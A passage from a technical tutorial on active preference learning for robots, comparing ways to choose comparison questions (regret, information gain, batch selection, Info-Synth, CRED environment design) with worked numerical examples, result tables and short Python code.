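| Extended Driver | Median about 0.05 after ten questions | Close to 0 after eight | 92% | 96% |
| Mobile robot | Mean about 0.15 after eight | Near 0 in most trials after five | 99% | 99% |

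Choosing questions by regret never estimated the weights more accurately than choosing them by information gain. On Driver, regret ended with a larger weight error but an equally good drive, and on the mobile robot both methods estimated the weights badly. The questions chosen by regret were also easier to answer, although the score contains no term for difficulty. Two paths with a high regret differ a lot in cost for at least one plausible user, who would therefore rarely confuse them.

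A learner that ignores weight differences with no effect in one setting may choose badly in another. For example, with the 2.5 km detour, the candidates with grass weights of −2 and −4 should no longer take the same route. To see how far errors carry over, Wilde and colleagues moved the other car to five new starting positions in Driver. Path error in the new scenes had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the original scene, but only 0.28 with weight error. On Extended Driver the figures were 0.80 and 0.27. On the mobile robot's map, neither error predicted performance on new routes, because a robot that never crosses an area learns little about how the user feels about it. Accurate weights still had an advantage in Driver, where the learned drive was the best one in every scene when alignment was about 0.98 or more.

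Computing regret also requires a planner that can find the best path for any weights, which is easy on a map but hard for a car or a robot arm. For the driving tasks, Wilde and colleagues precomputed the best paths for 200 sampled weight vectors and corrected the planner's mistakes with a table of stored paths. They did not have real people answer the questions.

### Which score to use now

The APReL library, by Bıyık and colleagues, includes these three scores and two more, disagreement and Thompson sampling. Disagreement selects two weight vectors that are both likely but disagree strongly, then shows the best trajectory for each. Thompson sampling is designed to keep regret low during the questioning, so that the learner finds a good trajectory quickly. Bıyık and colleagues recommend regret and Thompson sampling when the goal is the best trajectory, and treat learning the whole reward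 function as a separate problem. This distinction is useful because a robot that will always do the same job needs only the right behaviour for that job, while one that will work in many places needs weights that also work in new places.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) tries to combine the two aims. It builds on the observation that reducing uncertainty about the weights can be the wrong goal, but it does not need a planner that finds the best behaviour for every possible reward.

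Research from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment* (2026), which studies comparisons between language model responses, recommends asking about pairs with a small difference in reward, arguing that they are the most ambiguous and therefore the most informative. For one of its two algorithms, it proves that the number of answers needed is close to the minimum for the particular problem, whereas earlier guarantees mostly covered the worst case.

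Near-ties can arise in two ways, which helps explain the apparent conflict with the advice to ask easy questions. Two clips may be almost identical, so the answer gives almost no information about the weights. Or they may differ a lot in ways that balance out, like routes A and B for someone with a grass weight of exactly −1. Under the softmax model with β = 1, the information an answer gives about small changes in the weights is proportional to p(1 − p) times the square of the feature difference, where p is the probability of picking A. For a given feature difference, p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a tie and about 0.05 at a reward gap of 3, so a balanced question is best for refining an estimate that is already good.

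While the candidates still differ widely, the learner can find questions for which they confidently predict different answers. Later, the remaining candidates are similar, and any question that separates them is a near-tie under all of them. Wilde and colleagues observed this with information gain on Driver, where the median chance of a correct answer had fallen to 90% by the third question. A language-model developer can ask several people about the same near-tie and average out their mistakes. A robot with one user and ten questions has less opportunity to do this, so there is more reason to stop when the easy questions run out.

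## Computing the question: optimisation, sampled pools and batches

An acquisition function can score any question, but the learner still has to search for questions that score well. In the driving task, it searches for two sequences of steering and acceleration commands that produce an informative pair of drives. The search method affects what the learner finds out and how long the person waits between questions.

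### Searching over the controls

Sadigh splits each trajectory into a scenario and a response. The scenario is the start state plus the actions of all the other agents, and the response is the control sequence of the car that the person is judging. Both clips in a question share a scenario, so the learner has to choose the start state, the other agents' actions and two control sequences. It looks for the values with the highest volume-removal score, using only trajectories that obey the dynamics.

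One search runs like this:

1. Draw a sample of weight vectors from the current belief.
2. Pick starting values for the unknowns, simulate both trajectories and compute their feature difference ψ.
3. Compute each answer's probability under every sampled weight vector, and average these to get the score.
4. Work out how the score would change if each unknown changed slightly.
5. Adjust the unknowns to raise the score, and repeat from step 2 until no small change helps.

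The sampling in step 1 makes step 4 possible because it turns the score into a plain average that the learner can differentiate. Sadigh uses samples for this reason, although efficient algorithms exist for computing the removed volume itself. The learner then uses the chain rule to differentiate the score with respect to the controls, working back through ψ and the features. Step 5 uses a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the curvature of the score from successive gradients. This helps it choose better steps than it would by following the slope alone.

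The route example shows the search with a single unknown. Route A is 1 km long and half on grass, while route B avoids grass and has an adjustable length L. With β = 1 and grass weights of 0, −2 and −4, A's reward minus B's is L − 1, L − 2 and L − 3, respectively. At L = 1.5 km, the average probability of picking A is 0.39, which is also the score. Lengthening B by 0.1 km raises the score by about 0.02, so the search makes B longer. It stops at L = 2 km, where the average probability of picking A is 0.5 and the score reaches its maximum of 0.5. A learner with a fixed list of routes could ask this question only if the list included a 2 km detour.

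In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues found that their method converged to the desired reward faster than a version that didn't choose questions actively and another that didn't synthesise them. They had expected a discrete set of questions to be ineffective because driving queries are continuous and high-dimensional. Later results on other tasks were less favourable to direct optimisation.

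### Why direct optimisation is slow

The score in the route example has a single peak, but in a driving task it can have many. Suppose the best question compares passing on the left with passing on the right, and the search starts with two passes on the left. Moving one of them gradually to the right would take the car through the one it is passing, and the score may drop along the way. If it does, the search stops at the best pair of left-hand passes. Sadigh points out that even a perfect search may achieve little, because the feasible trajectories may not contain a useful question.

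The number of unknowns also grows quickly. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, give it as

2 × (time steps × controls per step) + size of the start state.

Excluding the start state, this comes to 48 for their Swimmer task and 266 for Fetch. They had to shorten the original tasks to keep direct optimisation manageable. If a simulator doesn't supply derivatives, the optimiser has to estimate them by changing each control in turn and rerunning the simulation, so each extra control adds a run to every step.

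Bıyık and Sadigh measured the average time per question for direct optimisation and for batches of ten questions chosen from a pool. The batch figures below are for successive elimination, one of their four batch algorithms.

| Task | Direct optimisation | Batches of ten | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 79.2 s | 5.5 s | 14 |
| Mountain Car | 96.4 s | 3.8 s | 25 |
| Tosser | 149.3 s | 3.9 s | 38 |
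| Lunar Lander | 177.4 s | 4.1 s | 43 |
| Swimmer | 188.9 s | 4.1 s | 46 |

At these speeds, ten Swimmer questions take 31 minutes to compute by direct optimisation and 41 seconds as a batch. The number of unknowns doesn't fully explain the differences between tasks. Tosser has fewer controls than Driver but takes almost twice as long, probably because of its long simulation.

The extra computing didn't always pay off, since direct optimisation learned poorly on Lunar Lander and Tosser.

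### Scoring a random pool

For the batch methods, Bıyık and Sadigh drew 500,000 random pairs of trajectories, computed ψ once per pair and reused the values in every experiment. The learner then only has to score the stored vectors under the current belief. The search checks every candidate, so it can't get stuck at a local optimum. It doesn't need derivatives, and trajectory length no longer affects it.

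A random pool can contain nearly every useful question even though it covers the controls very thinly. A Driver question has 20 control values, so 500,000 points allow fewer than two levels per value (1.93²⁰ ≈ 500,000). But the person's answer depends only on ψ, which has four components, and in four dimensions the same number of points allows about 27 levels per component. Two very different pairs of drives can have the same ψ, and only one of them has to be in the pool.

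This argument assumes that random controls reach all the relevant values of ψ. In the Mountain Car tutorial, the car almost never climbed the hill in random trajectories, so a pool of them would contain hardly any questions about successful climbs. Enlarging the pool is an inefficient remedy because computing time grows in proportion to its size.

Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that sampling the pool in advance may bias the comparison of computing times. They argue that the sampling is easy to spread over many processors, and that choosing pool questions one at a time would still be slow. The learner would have to draw new weights and search the pool again after every answer, and it couldn't do this for several questions in parallel.

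The table also combines two changes, from optimisation to a pool and from single questions to batches. A rough estimate can separate them. Choosing a batch of ten took about 40 to 55 seconds, and the four batch algorithms took nearly the same time, so most of it probably went on drawing weights and scoring the pool. A single question from a pool needs both steps too, so it would also take about 40 to 55 seconds. That is faster than direct optimisation on every task but about ten times slower per question than a batch. Bıyık and Sadigh expected one-at-a-time learning to get worse with a pool, but their results suggest that it might have improved on Lunar Lander and Tosser.

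### Choosing ten questions at once

In a batch, the learner picks all the questions before it sees any answers. If it takes the ten highest-scoring questions, many may be near-copies, and the answer to one would make the others mostly redundant. Ideally, it would choose the batch whose answers together provide the most information. But there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to pick ten questions from 200, and checking them all at a million batches per second would take around 700 years.

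Bıyık and Sadigh therefore keep the 200 highest-scoring questions in the pool and use one of four shortcuts to pick ten of them:

- Greedy selection takes the ten highest scores and ignores similarity.
- Medoid selection groups the ψ vectors into ten clusters and takes the most central question from each. Taking the average of each cluster wouldn't work, because there may be no pair of trajectories with that ψ.
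- Boundary medoid selection does the same, but uses only questions on the convex hull, the outer boundary of the ψ vectors.
- Successive elimination finds the two most similar questions, drops the one with the lower score and repeats until ten are left.

Here is successive elimination on five made-up questions, of which the learner can ask three.

| Question | ψ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.49 |
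| Q2 | (1.1, 0.2) | 0.50 |
| Q3 | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.46 |
| Q4 | (0.3, 1.2) | 0.44 |
| Q5 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.41 |

Q1 and Q2 are the closest pair, at a distance of 0.1, so the method removes Q1, which has the lower score. The next closest pair is Q3 and Q4, at 0.22, and the method removes Q4. The batch is Q2, Q3 and Q5. Greedy selection would have chosen Q2, Q1 and Q3, and Q1 would have added little information beyond Q2.

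However, plain distance treats a question and its reversal as very different, even though they are equivalent, because showing the two clips in the opposite order changes ψ to −ψ. This especially affects boundary medoid selection, since a question and its reversal lie on opposite sides of the hull. The code below corrects for this by also measuring the distance to the reversed question.

```python
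from scipy.spatial.distance import cdist

def successive_elimination(psi, score, b):
    keep = list(range(len(psi)))
    while len(keep) > b:
        P = psi[keep]
        dist = np.minimum(cdist(P, P), cdist(P, -P))
        np.fill_diagonal(dist, np.inf)
        i, j = np.unravel_index(dist.argmin(), dist.shape)
        keep.pop(i if score[keep[i]] < score[keep[j]] else j)
    return keep
```

On the linear system, averaged over ten runs, successive elimination did best, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection. The first three methods, which spread the questions out, were all significantly better than greedy selection. The order was less clear on the other tasks, although successive elimination was best on Mountain Car and Tosser. Some of the benefit may come from avoiding nearly identical clips, which have a ψ close to zero and can score highly under volume removal.

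A later method handles score and similarity in a single formula. A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over subsets that makes similar items unlikely to appear together. Bıyık and colleagues build a matrix with the entries

L_ij = q_i q_j exp(−‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖² / (2σ²)),

where q is a question's score and σ sets how close two questions must be to count as similar. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of its part of the matrix. For two questions, the determinant is q_i² q_j² (1 − S²), where S is the exponential term. With σ = 0.5, the factor 1 − S² is 0.04 for Q1 and Q2 but 0.997 for Q2 and Q3.

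Finding the most probable batch is NP-hard, so Bıyık and colleagues add one question at a time, each time choosing the one that gives the largest determinant. In the example, this greedy method selects Q2, Q3 and Q5 again. They also devised a rounding algorithm that is guaranteed to find a batch within a factor of eᵏ of the highest probability, where k is the batch size. This guarantee is weak, since the factor is about 22,000 for ten questions, and the algorithm takes much longer than the greedy method on large batches. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues reported that batches from a determinantal point process outperformed all four of the 2018 methods on four robotics tasks, significantly in all but one comparison.

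### What the batch guarantee covers

Bıyık and Sadigh extend the guarantee for volume removal to batches. With b questions per batch, greedy selection and successive elimination need b times as many questions for the same guarantee. For batches of ten and a target of 95%, the upper bound is 30 times the number of questions the best adaptive strategy needs.

The factor is this large because the proof counts only one question per batch. Both algorithms keep the highest-scoring question, so each batch makes at least as much progress as that question would alone, and the proof assumes that the other nine remove nothing. It therefore can't show that a varied batch helps, and its guarantee is the same for greedy selection and successive elimination, although successive elimination did better in practice.

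Medoid selection has no such guarantee because the highest-scoring question may not be the centre of its cluster. The step-by-step method for determinantal point processes keeps that question because the determinant for a single question is its squared score. The same argument should therefore apply to this method. The batch guarantee also has all the limitations of the single-question guarantee.

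Batches have practical advantages that the guarantee doesn't cover. Several people with similar preferences can answer the questions in parallel, and a slow model such as a Gaussian process needs refitting only once per batch. However, the learner adapts less often. Bıyık and Sadigh choose the first batch at random, so with a batch size of ten, someone who answered only ten questions would see no actively chosen ones. They suggest starting with small batches and making them larger over time, since the first questions are the most informative.

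### Solving for the question almost directly

Info-Synth, the method in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, needs neither a pool nor a search over controls. It represents each option, such as a set of controller settings, as a point in space, and assumes the person has an ideal point w and prefers options closer to it. With a weighted sum of features, by contrast, more of a good feature is always better.

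Its choice model assumes that people judge distances less accurately when they are large. If D_p and D_q are the squared distances from w to options p and q, the probability of choosing p is

P(p) = Φ( (D_q − D_p) / (σ₀ √(D_q² + D_p²)) ),

where Φ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and σ₀ sets the noise. Suppose the person's ideal is (4, 2), σ₀ is 0.5 and the two options lie at a distance r on either side of (2, 1), along the first axis.

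| r | Options | Chance of picking the closer one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (2.1, 1) and (1.9, 1) | 56% |
| 2.24 | (4.24, 1) and (−0.24, 1) | 87% |
| 20 | (22, 1) and (−18, 1) | 63% |

With constant noise, by contrast, the most distant pair would be the easiest to judge.

To choose a question, Info-Synth summarises the belief about w by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. It then follows three steps:

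1. Centre the two options on μ, so that both answers are equally likely.
2. Place them along the direction in which w is most uncertain, which is the principal eigenvector of Σ.
3. Search for the distance r that makes the person's answer as predictable as possible given w, starting from the square root of the total variance.

For a mean of (2, 1) and a covariance of diag(4, 1), the first axis is the most uncertain direction. The search for r starts at √(4 + 1) = 2.24, which gives the options (4.24, 1) and (−0.24, 1). Suppose the learner uses this pair and the person picks the first option without error. The mean then moves to (3.6, 1), and the variance along the first axis falls from 4 to about 1.45. This is still greater than the second axis's variance of 1, so the next question also lies along the first axis, with a starting pair of (5.16, 1) and (2.03, 1). Once the variance along the first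 axis drops below 1, the questions switch to the second axis.

The derivation makes several approximations. The first is to treat the belief as Gaussian, although a single answer skews it. In the example, the ideal has only a 42% chance of lying to the right of the new mean, so the two answers to the second question are no longer equally likely. The effect is small, because the uncertainty about an error-free answer is still 0.98 bits out of a possible 1.

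The derivation also treats the two parts of information gain separately, first finding a midpoint that makes the answers equally likely and then the direction and distance that make the person most certain of their answer. More than one midpoint gives even odds. In the example, raising both options by the same amount along the second axis would keep the odds even, but centring on the mean is still the right choice because the shift would move both options farther from most plausible ideals and make the answers less certain.

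To find the direction, the derivation maximises the average size of the expression inside Φ as a substitute for minimising the person's uncertainty. Using this substitute for r as well would give the same distance at every noise level. In practice, the best distance does depend on the noise, so the search for r uses the actual uncertainty. (The appendix prints "arg max" in this step where the main text correctly has "arg min".)

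A bigger concern is that the choice model depends only on the ratio of the two options' distances from the ideal, so it treats options at distances of 0.01 and 0.02 as being as easy to tell apart as options at 1 and 2. As the belief narrows, the two options move closer together, and the model still predicts confident answers even though a real person would eventually see no difference. An "about equal" button or a minimum distance between the options would help.

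### Using Info-Synth with a fixed set of options

Sometimes the learner can show only existing options. Replacing each computed point with the nearest existing option may produce a pair with the wrong midpoint or direction, so *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* proposes two ways of matching whole pairs. Both shortlist available pairs, then compute the exact information gain only for the shortlisted pairs.

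Pair M-dist, designed for spaces with few dimensions, shortlists the pairs that should lose the least information compared with the computed pair. It estimates this loss from the curvature of information gain around the computed pair, so a shift in a harmless direction counts for less than an equal shift in a harmful one. Computing this curvature becomes expensive in many dimensions, where Pair Opt-dist uses a simpler penalty:

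η = Σᵢ (bᵢ − μᵢ)² / Σᵢᵢ + λ ‖(p − q) − 2r v₁‖².

Here b is the pair's midpoint, Σᵢᵢ is the variance along axis i and v₁ is the most uncertain direction. In the example, a midpoint that is off by 1 adds 0.25 to the penalty if the error is along the first axis and 1 if it is along the second, where the belief is narrower. The second term compares the gap between the options with the ideal gap. Its weight λ is 0.1 times the number of dimensions divided by the total variance, or 0.04 in the example. Swapping p and q changes this term, so a program should check both orders.

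In a test with 100 options in ten dimensions, Pair M-dist learned as well as a method that scored every pair, and took less time. A nearest-neighbour method eventually stopped improving in that test, but it kept up when there were 500 options, presumably because a suitable pair was usually near the computed one.

When any point is allowed, Info-Synth saves far more computation. The number of operations it needs per question grows with the number of belief samples times d², where d is the number of dimensions. Scoring a pool of P pairs takes P × d operations per sample. With 500 options in four dimensions there are 124,750 pairs, so scoring them all takes roughly 31,000 times as many operations as Info-Synth. This comparison leaves out drawing the belief samples, which both methods must do.

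### Tuning a robot's controller

The robot experiment suits Info-Synth because the simulator can run any combination of settings. A unicycle robot follows a curved path using three gains, which determine how strongly it corrects errors along the path, to the side and in its heading. Each question compares two sets of gains. The learner works with the logarithms of the gains, so doubling a gain is the same size step whether the gain is small or large.

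The paths included a hairpin, a sharp turn and a figure of eight, and in some runs the robot started one unit to the side of the path or facing 45° away from it. A program simulated the engineer's choices. It measured how far the robot strayed from the path in each run, averaged this error over several paths or starting positions, and usually chose the gains with the smaller average.

Info-Synth performed best even though its choice model was based on distance to an ideal point, while the program's answers depended on the difference in tracking error. But the program could always measure the error of both runs. An engineer watching two similar runs might not see which was better, and the experiment didn't test that.

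In a simple noise-free task, Info-Synth may offer little advantage over other ways of synthesising questions. On synthetic data, it performed about as well as an earlier synthesis method at σ₀ = 0.001 and outperformed it only at σ₀ = 0.1. The earlier method was designed for a different choice model, which favoured Info-Synth in the comparison.

### When to optimise, sample or batch

For tasks like Driver, with only a few features, a large random pool is a good starting point. The designer can build it once and reuse it for every participant, and it doesn't require a differentiable simulator. Before using the pool, the designer should check that it contains the kinds of behaviour people are likely to want.

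Direct optimisation makes more sense when random controls rarely produce those behaviours, provided the simulator is fast and there are few controls. Starting the search from several of the best pairs in a pool reduces the risk of a poor local optimum. If the learner also keeps the best pair in the pool as a fallback, the result can never score lower than that pair.

Info-Synth avoids most of this work if the options are settings that the simulator can combine freely and people are likely to prefer some middle value. It doesn't transfer directly to driving with a weighted-sum reward, because there is no ideal point and the dynamics may not allow a trajectory with the computed features.

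Batches are most useful when sessions are long, several people answer at once, or the model is slow to refit. For a person who will answer only ten questions, it is better to choose them one at a time or in groups of two or three. The learner can shorten the wait between questions by computing the next question for each of the two possible answers while the person is still watching the clips.

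## Building questions from guessed preferences and altered environments

A pool of random trajectories works for Driver because almost any short sequence of steering and acceleration commands produces some kind of drive, but random choices at every junction of a street map rarely produce a route anyone would want. Tung, Hayes and Roncone, who developed the CRED method, point out that the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length. On one of their test maps, a robot has to cross a grid of 15 × 15 squares from corner to corner, which takes at least 28 steps. If it picks each step at random from four directions, its chance of following a shortest route is about one in 1.8 billion, so even a million random trajectories would almost certainly include none.

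Wilde and colleagues saw this difference between tasks in their own tests. On Driver, information gain worked equally well with random drives and with drives that were optimal for some set of weights. On their mobile-robot map, random paths led to "very poor performance", so they used the same optimal paths for information gain as for their regret method.

### From a guess to a trajectory

A learner can get purposeful trajectories by drawing a possible weight vector from its belief and computing the best trajectory for a person with those weights.

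*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple form of this idea. The agent draws two guesses about the person's preferences, plans for each and asks the person to compare the results. This keeps the agent close to behaviour that is probably good, but it wastes questions when the agent's belief strongly favours one route. If 90% of the belief favours one route and 10% favours another, two random draws lead to the same route 82% of the time, and the person sees two identical clips.

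In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) also plan for sampled rewards, but they use the resulting policies to choose what to ask about. In their example, a robot has four steps to collect food for someone whose tastes are unknown. Both plausible plans collect the cherry and skip the pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn.

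CRED shows the planned trajectories to the person directly. It first appeared in the 2025 workshop paper *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, and the longer *CRED* paper followed at a robotics conference in 2026. The "counterfactual reasoning" in the name is the question "what if these were the true weights?", which the learner works through for several guesses:

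1. Sample N weight vectors from the belief.
2. Keep M of them that point in very different directions, adding one at a time by cosine similarity.
3. For each of the M guesses, compute a policy that maximises the reward and run it to get a trajectory.
4. Compute the information gain of every pair of trajectories and return the best pair.

With M = 10, this takes ten planner runs and compares 45 pairs. In Python, `plan` and `features` depend on the task, and `scores` is the earlier function that returns volume removal and information gain:

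```python
def diverse(W, m):                  # W: one sampled weight vector per row
    U = W / np.linalg.norm(W, axis=1, keepdims=True)
    keep = [0]
    while len(keep) < m:
        nearest = (U @ U[keep].T).max(axis=1)
        keep.append(nearest.argmin())
    return W[keep]

def best_pair(W, env, m):
    options = [plan(w, env) for w in diverse(W, m)]
    best = (0, None)
    for a, b in itertools.combinations(options, 2):
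        psi = features(a, env) - features(b, env)
        p = 1 / (1 + np.exp(-W @ psi))
        gain = scores(np.column_stack([p, 1 - p]))[1]
        if gain > best[0]:
            best = (gain, (a, b))
    return best
```

The M guesses only supply the trajectories. The code scores each pair of trajectories with the whole sample W, so a question built from an extreme guess looks useful only if the answer would also shift the rest of the belief.

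### When every guess leads to the same route

Suppose both routes from the earlier example, A (1 km) and B (1.5 km), are paved. The learner has two equally likely guesses about the person's weights on distance and grass, (−1, 0) for someone who only wants a short route and (−1, −4) for someone who also wants to avoid grass. Route A is best under both guesses. Because neither route crosses grass, both guesses also predict the same answer when the person compares A with B, so no question on this map can reveal how the person feels about grass.

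The learner can edit the map instead. The table shows what happens as it turns more of route A into grass, with β = 1.

| Grass on route A | Best route, short-route guess | Best route, grass-avoiding guess | Information gain of the best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | A | 0 bits |
| 0.1 km | A | A | 0 bits |
| 0.5 km | A | B | 0.15 bits |
| 1 km | A | B | 0.34 bits |

With 0.5 km of grass, this is the original route question, and someone who avoids grass chooses A 18% of the time. With 1 km of grass, they choose A 3% of the time, so the answer separates the two guesses better.

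CRED writes this search as a problem with two levels. If θ stands for the parts of the environment that the learner can change, the objective is

max over θ of F(ξ_A, ξ_B, θ), where (ξ_A, ξ_B) is the pair with the highest information gain in environment θ.

F is the information gain as a function of both the trajectory pair and the environment. The inner level finds the most informative pair in a given environment, and the outer level finds the environment whose best pair gives the most information. In practice, the learner solves the inner level only approximately, because it considers only the trajectories generated from its M guesses.

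The table also shows why gradient methods suit the outer level badly. Up to 0.125 km of grass, the planner returns the same route for both guesses and F stays at zero, so its slope gives no hint that more grass would help. CRED uses Bayesian optimisation instead, which fits a Gaussian process to the values of F found so far. For any untested environment, the Gaussian process gives a predicted value μ(θ) and an uncertainty σ(θ). The outer loop then repeats these steps a fixed number of times:

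1. Propose the environment with the highest μ(θ) + κσ(θ).
2. Run the inner algorithm there to get the best pair and its information gain.
3. Add the result to the Gaussian process.

When the search ends, the learner shows the person the best pair it found, in the environment where it found it. The constant κ controls how much the search favours unfamiliar environments. Suppose the predicted gain is 0.3 bits with an uncertainty of 0.05 for a light wind, and 0.2 bits with an uncertainty of 0.2 for a strong one. With κ = 2, the upper estimates are 0.4 and 0.6, so the learner tries the strong wind next. With κ = 0.5, the estimates are 0.325 and 0.3, so the learner tries the light wind.

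Before CRED, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) used information gain to propose new driving scenes to an engineer who writes the reward function by hand. The engineer revises the function to work in the proposed scene, and the program treats the revision as evidence about the true weights. The engineer therefore sees difficult scenes before the car encounters them on the road. In CRED, the person only has to choose between two trajectories.

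### What the learner can change

The 2026 paper tested the method on three tasks with different planners.

| Task | What the learner changes | How it computes a trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Wind power | Reinforcement learning with PPO, a widely used algorithm |
| Carrying coffee across a table | Positions of seven kinds of object, such as a laptop and fruit | CHOMP, a trajectory optimiser |
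| Street navigation | Surfaces of the roads on the shortest route | Value iteration, which computes the best move at every junction |

Wind power is a single number, but a table layout takes 112 yes-or-no values, a 4 × 4 grid for each kind of object. Bayesian optimisation works poorly with so many variables. CRED therefore uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress layouts into 20 numbers and turn such numbers back into layouts, so the outer loop searches over 20 numbers instead of 112. On the 15 × 15 grid, Tung and colleagues compressed 225 squares of terrain into five numbers.

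Compression doesn't always help. For a small street network with 36 editable values, such as travel times and slopes, the workshop paper reports that searching over the values directly worked better than compressing them.

### How well it learned in simulation

The tests used ten simulated users per task. To make the users differ, the researchers drew 1,000 random weight vectors, grouped them into ten clusters and used the cluster centres as the users' true weights. They measured reward correlation over a grid of feature vectors.

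By the end of the simulations, the mean correlation was 0.998 on Lunar Lander, 0.979 on the table task and 0.906 on street navigation. It passed 0.95 within four questions on Lunar Lander and within ten on the table task, while navigation took around 16 questions to converge. Lunar Lander was the easiest test in one respect, since with two features the learner has to find only one angle.

Features on a full grid are uncorrelated, so this measure equals the alignment between the true and estimated weights after multiplying each weight by its feature's spread. The three results correspond to angles of roughly 4°, 12° and 25° between these scaled weights. The navigation estimate therefore still had a sizeable error, which could matter on a map with a close trade-off.

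CRED finished ahead of two baselines on all three tasks. The random-rollout baseline generates trajectories in advance by taking random actions, then chooses the pair with the highest information gain. The mean-belief baseline trains one policy on the average weights and adds variety by taking a random action 25% of the time (or, in the table task, by adding random noise to the path). The mean-belief baseline's correlation levelled off at around 0.6, and it stopped finding informative questions after about eight.

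Tung and colleagues explain that the trajectories in the mean-belief baseline look very similar. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in walking robots, whose behaviours stay similar when each policy continues training from the previous one. They instead train every new policy from scratch and compare its behaviour with that of earlier policies.

El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, also build questions around the current best guess. They tune a controller for three masses joined by springs. Each question compares the current best controller with a randomly chosen earlier one, from a starting position far from those already used. After 40 comparisons, the tuned controller settled the masses in 9.55 time steps on average, compared with 8.48 for a controller trained on the same number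 of comparisons, half of them chosen from a pool. El Hasnaouy and colleagues note that their synthesis method lacks an exploration term and can get stuck.

### Both parts together

The workshop paper tested how well the learned weights worked in places the learner had not asked about. In the grid task, the learner trained on one map and then planned routes on three others. In the street task, it trained on a made-up network with nine junctions and planned on real street maps. The table gives the average shortfall from the highest possible reward.

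| Method | Grid maps | Street maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random rollouts | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Mean belief | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| Mean belief, chosen environments | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Diverse guesses, fixed environment | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| CRED, with both parts | 0.70% | 0.01% |

Neither part of CRED beat random rollouts alone. Diverse guesses can't reveal a preference if the map gives it no effect on which trajectory is better, and a well-chosen map is of limited use if both trajectories come from nearly the same policy. The results varied a lot between runs, and CRED's advantage over all the other methods was statistically significant only on the grid maps. On the street maps, random rollouts came within a third of a percent of the best possible reward.

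The 2026 paper confirmed that removing either part led to slower learning or a less accurate final estimate on all three tasks. It also tested versions that chose environments at random instead of searching for them, a technique known as domain randomisation. Each version was given as many environments as CRED evaluated. CRED did better than all of them, except that random rollouts in random environments were competitive in street navigation.

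Random rollouts don't have to reach the goal. A robot that wanders back and forth over grass crosses far more of it than it would on any sensible route, so the feature differences are large and the answers are informative. A simulated user can answer such a question easily because it only compares weighted sums. The measure of success also covers a grid of feature vectors, including combinations that no sensible route would produce. Using simulated users and this measure favours random rollouts, but people in CRED's user study found these trajectories harder to compare.

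*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), whose idea CRED adapts, also tests chosen environments against random ones. Its learner uses demonstrations instead of comparisons. In a fixed maze with three goals, the expert always walks to the nearest one, so the demonstrations never reveal the other two. After two demonstrations in each of three chosen mazes, the learner had located all three goals and the strips of lava to avoid. Random mazes did not reveal all the goals, and some had no solution.

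Kleine Buening and colleagues choose the environment where the best policy under the current belief is likely to fall furthest short of the optimum. This avoids impossible mazes, because no policy can do much better than another in them. They tested the learned rewards in new versions of four continuous tasks and scored the results on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100.

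| Task | One fixed environment | Random environments | Chosen environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

For Hopper and HalfCheetah, two simulated walking bodies, the benefit seems to have come simply from varying the environments. In the maze and for Swimmer, it clearly mattered which environments were chosen. Random environments are therefore sensible to try first, since they need no outer search.

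### Costs and limits

With ten guesses and 20 proposed environments, the nested search takes 200 planner runs to produce one question. This is manageable for value iteration on a small street map. If each run means training a policy for one minute, the person waits more than three hours unless many runs happen in parallel. The workshop paper suggests training a single policy that adapts quickly to different weights. Lindner and colleagues save time by updating their candidate policies only at intervals and by starting from the previous ones. Reusing policies this way is harder in CRED because a policy trained for one wind strength may work badly at another.

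A planner that misses the best trajectory is less harmful, because the learner computes the score and the update from the features of the trajectories it actually shows. A poor trajectory can therefore make the question less informative without making the answer misleading.

The method also needs a simulator whose scenes a program can edit. He and Dragan mention a learned model of environments as an alternative. The edited scene has to make sense to a person, and maximising information gain doesn't ensure this. In the route example, it favours turning all of route A into grass. CRED also assumes that the same weights apply in every scene. Someone who accepts cutting across grass in a park may object to it in front of a neighbour's house, and the learner would treat the difference between the two answers as noise around a single weight.

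CRED's reward is a weighted sum of known features, so changing the environment can separate features that usually occur together but can't add a missing one. Altering the environment may also introduce new errors if an edit changes something the person notices but the features don't record.

The baselines reconstruct older methods within CRED's framework. Random rollouts follow *Asking Easy Questions*. The mean-belief policy stands in for a 2017 method by Paul Christiano and colleagues. That method trained a neural network on people's answers, while the reconstruction uses the average of a belief over linear weights. The results therefore compare ways of generating trajectories and don't rank the original systems.

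The experiments also omit Wilde and colleagues' regret method, which outperformed information gain on the mobile-robot map even with the same candidate paths. CRED might therefore improve if it scored its pairs by regret, at least when the aim is good behaviour on known maps.

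## Imagined behaviour from a learned model of the environment

The environment editing in *CRED* depends on a simulator whose settings a program can change. A robot that loads a dishwasher may have no simulator, only recordings of people moving it around. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) train a model of the environment on such recordings and use it to compute their questions. Their method, ReQueST (short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), also needs no list of features, because a neural network predicts the reward directly from the state, even if the state is an image.

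In ReQueST, the person watches one trajectory and labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, instead of comparing trajectories. Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons would also work in principle. Later methods use them.

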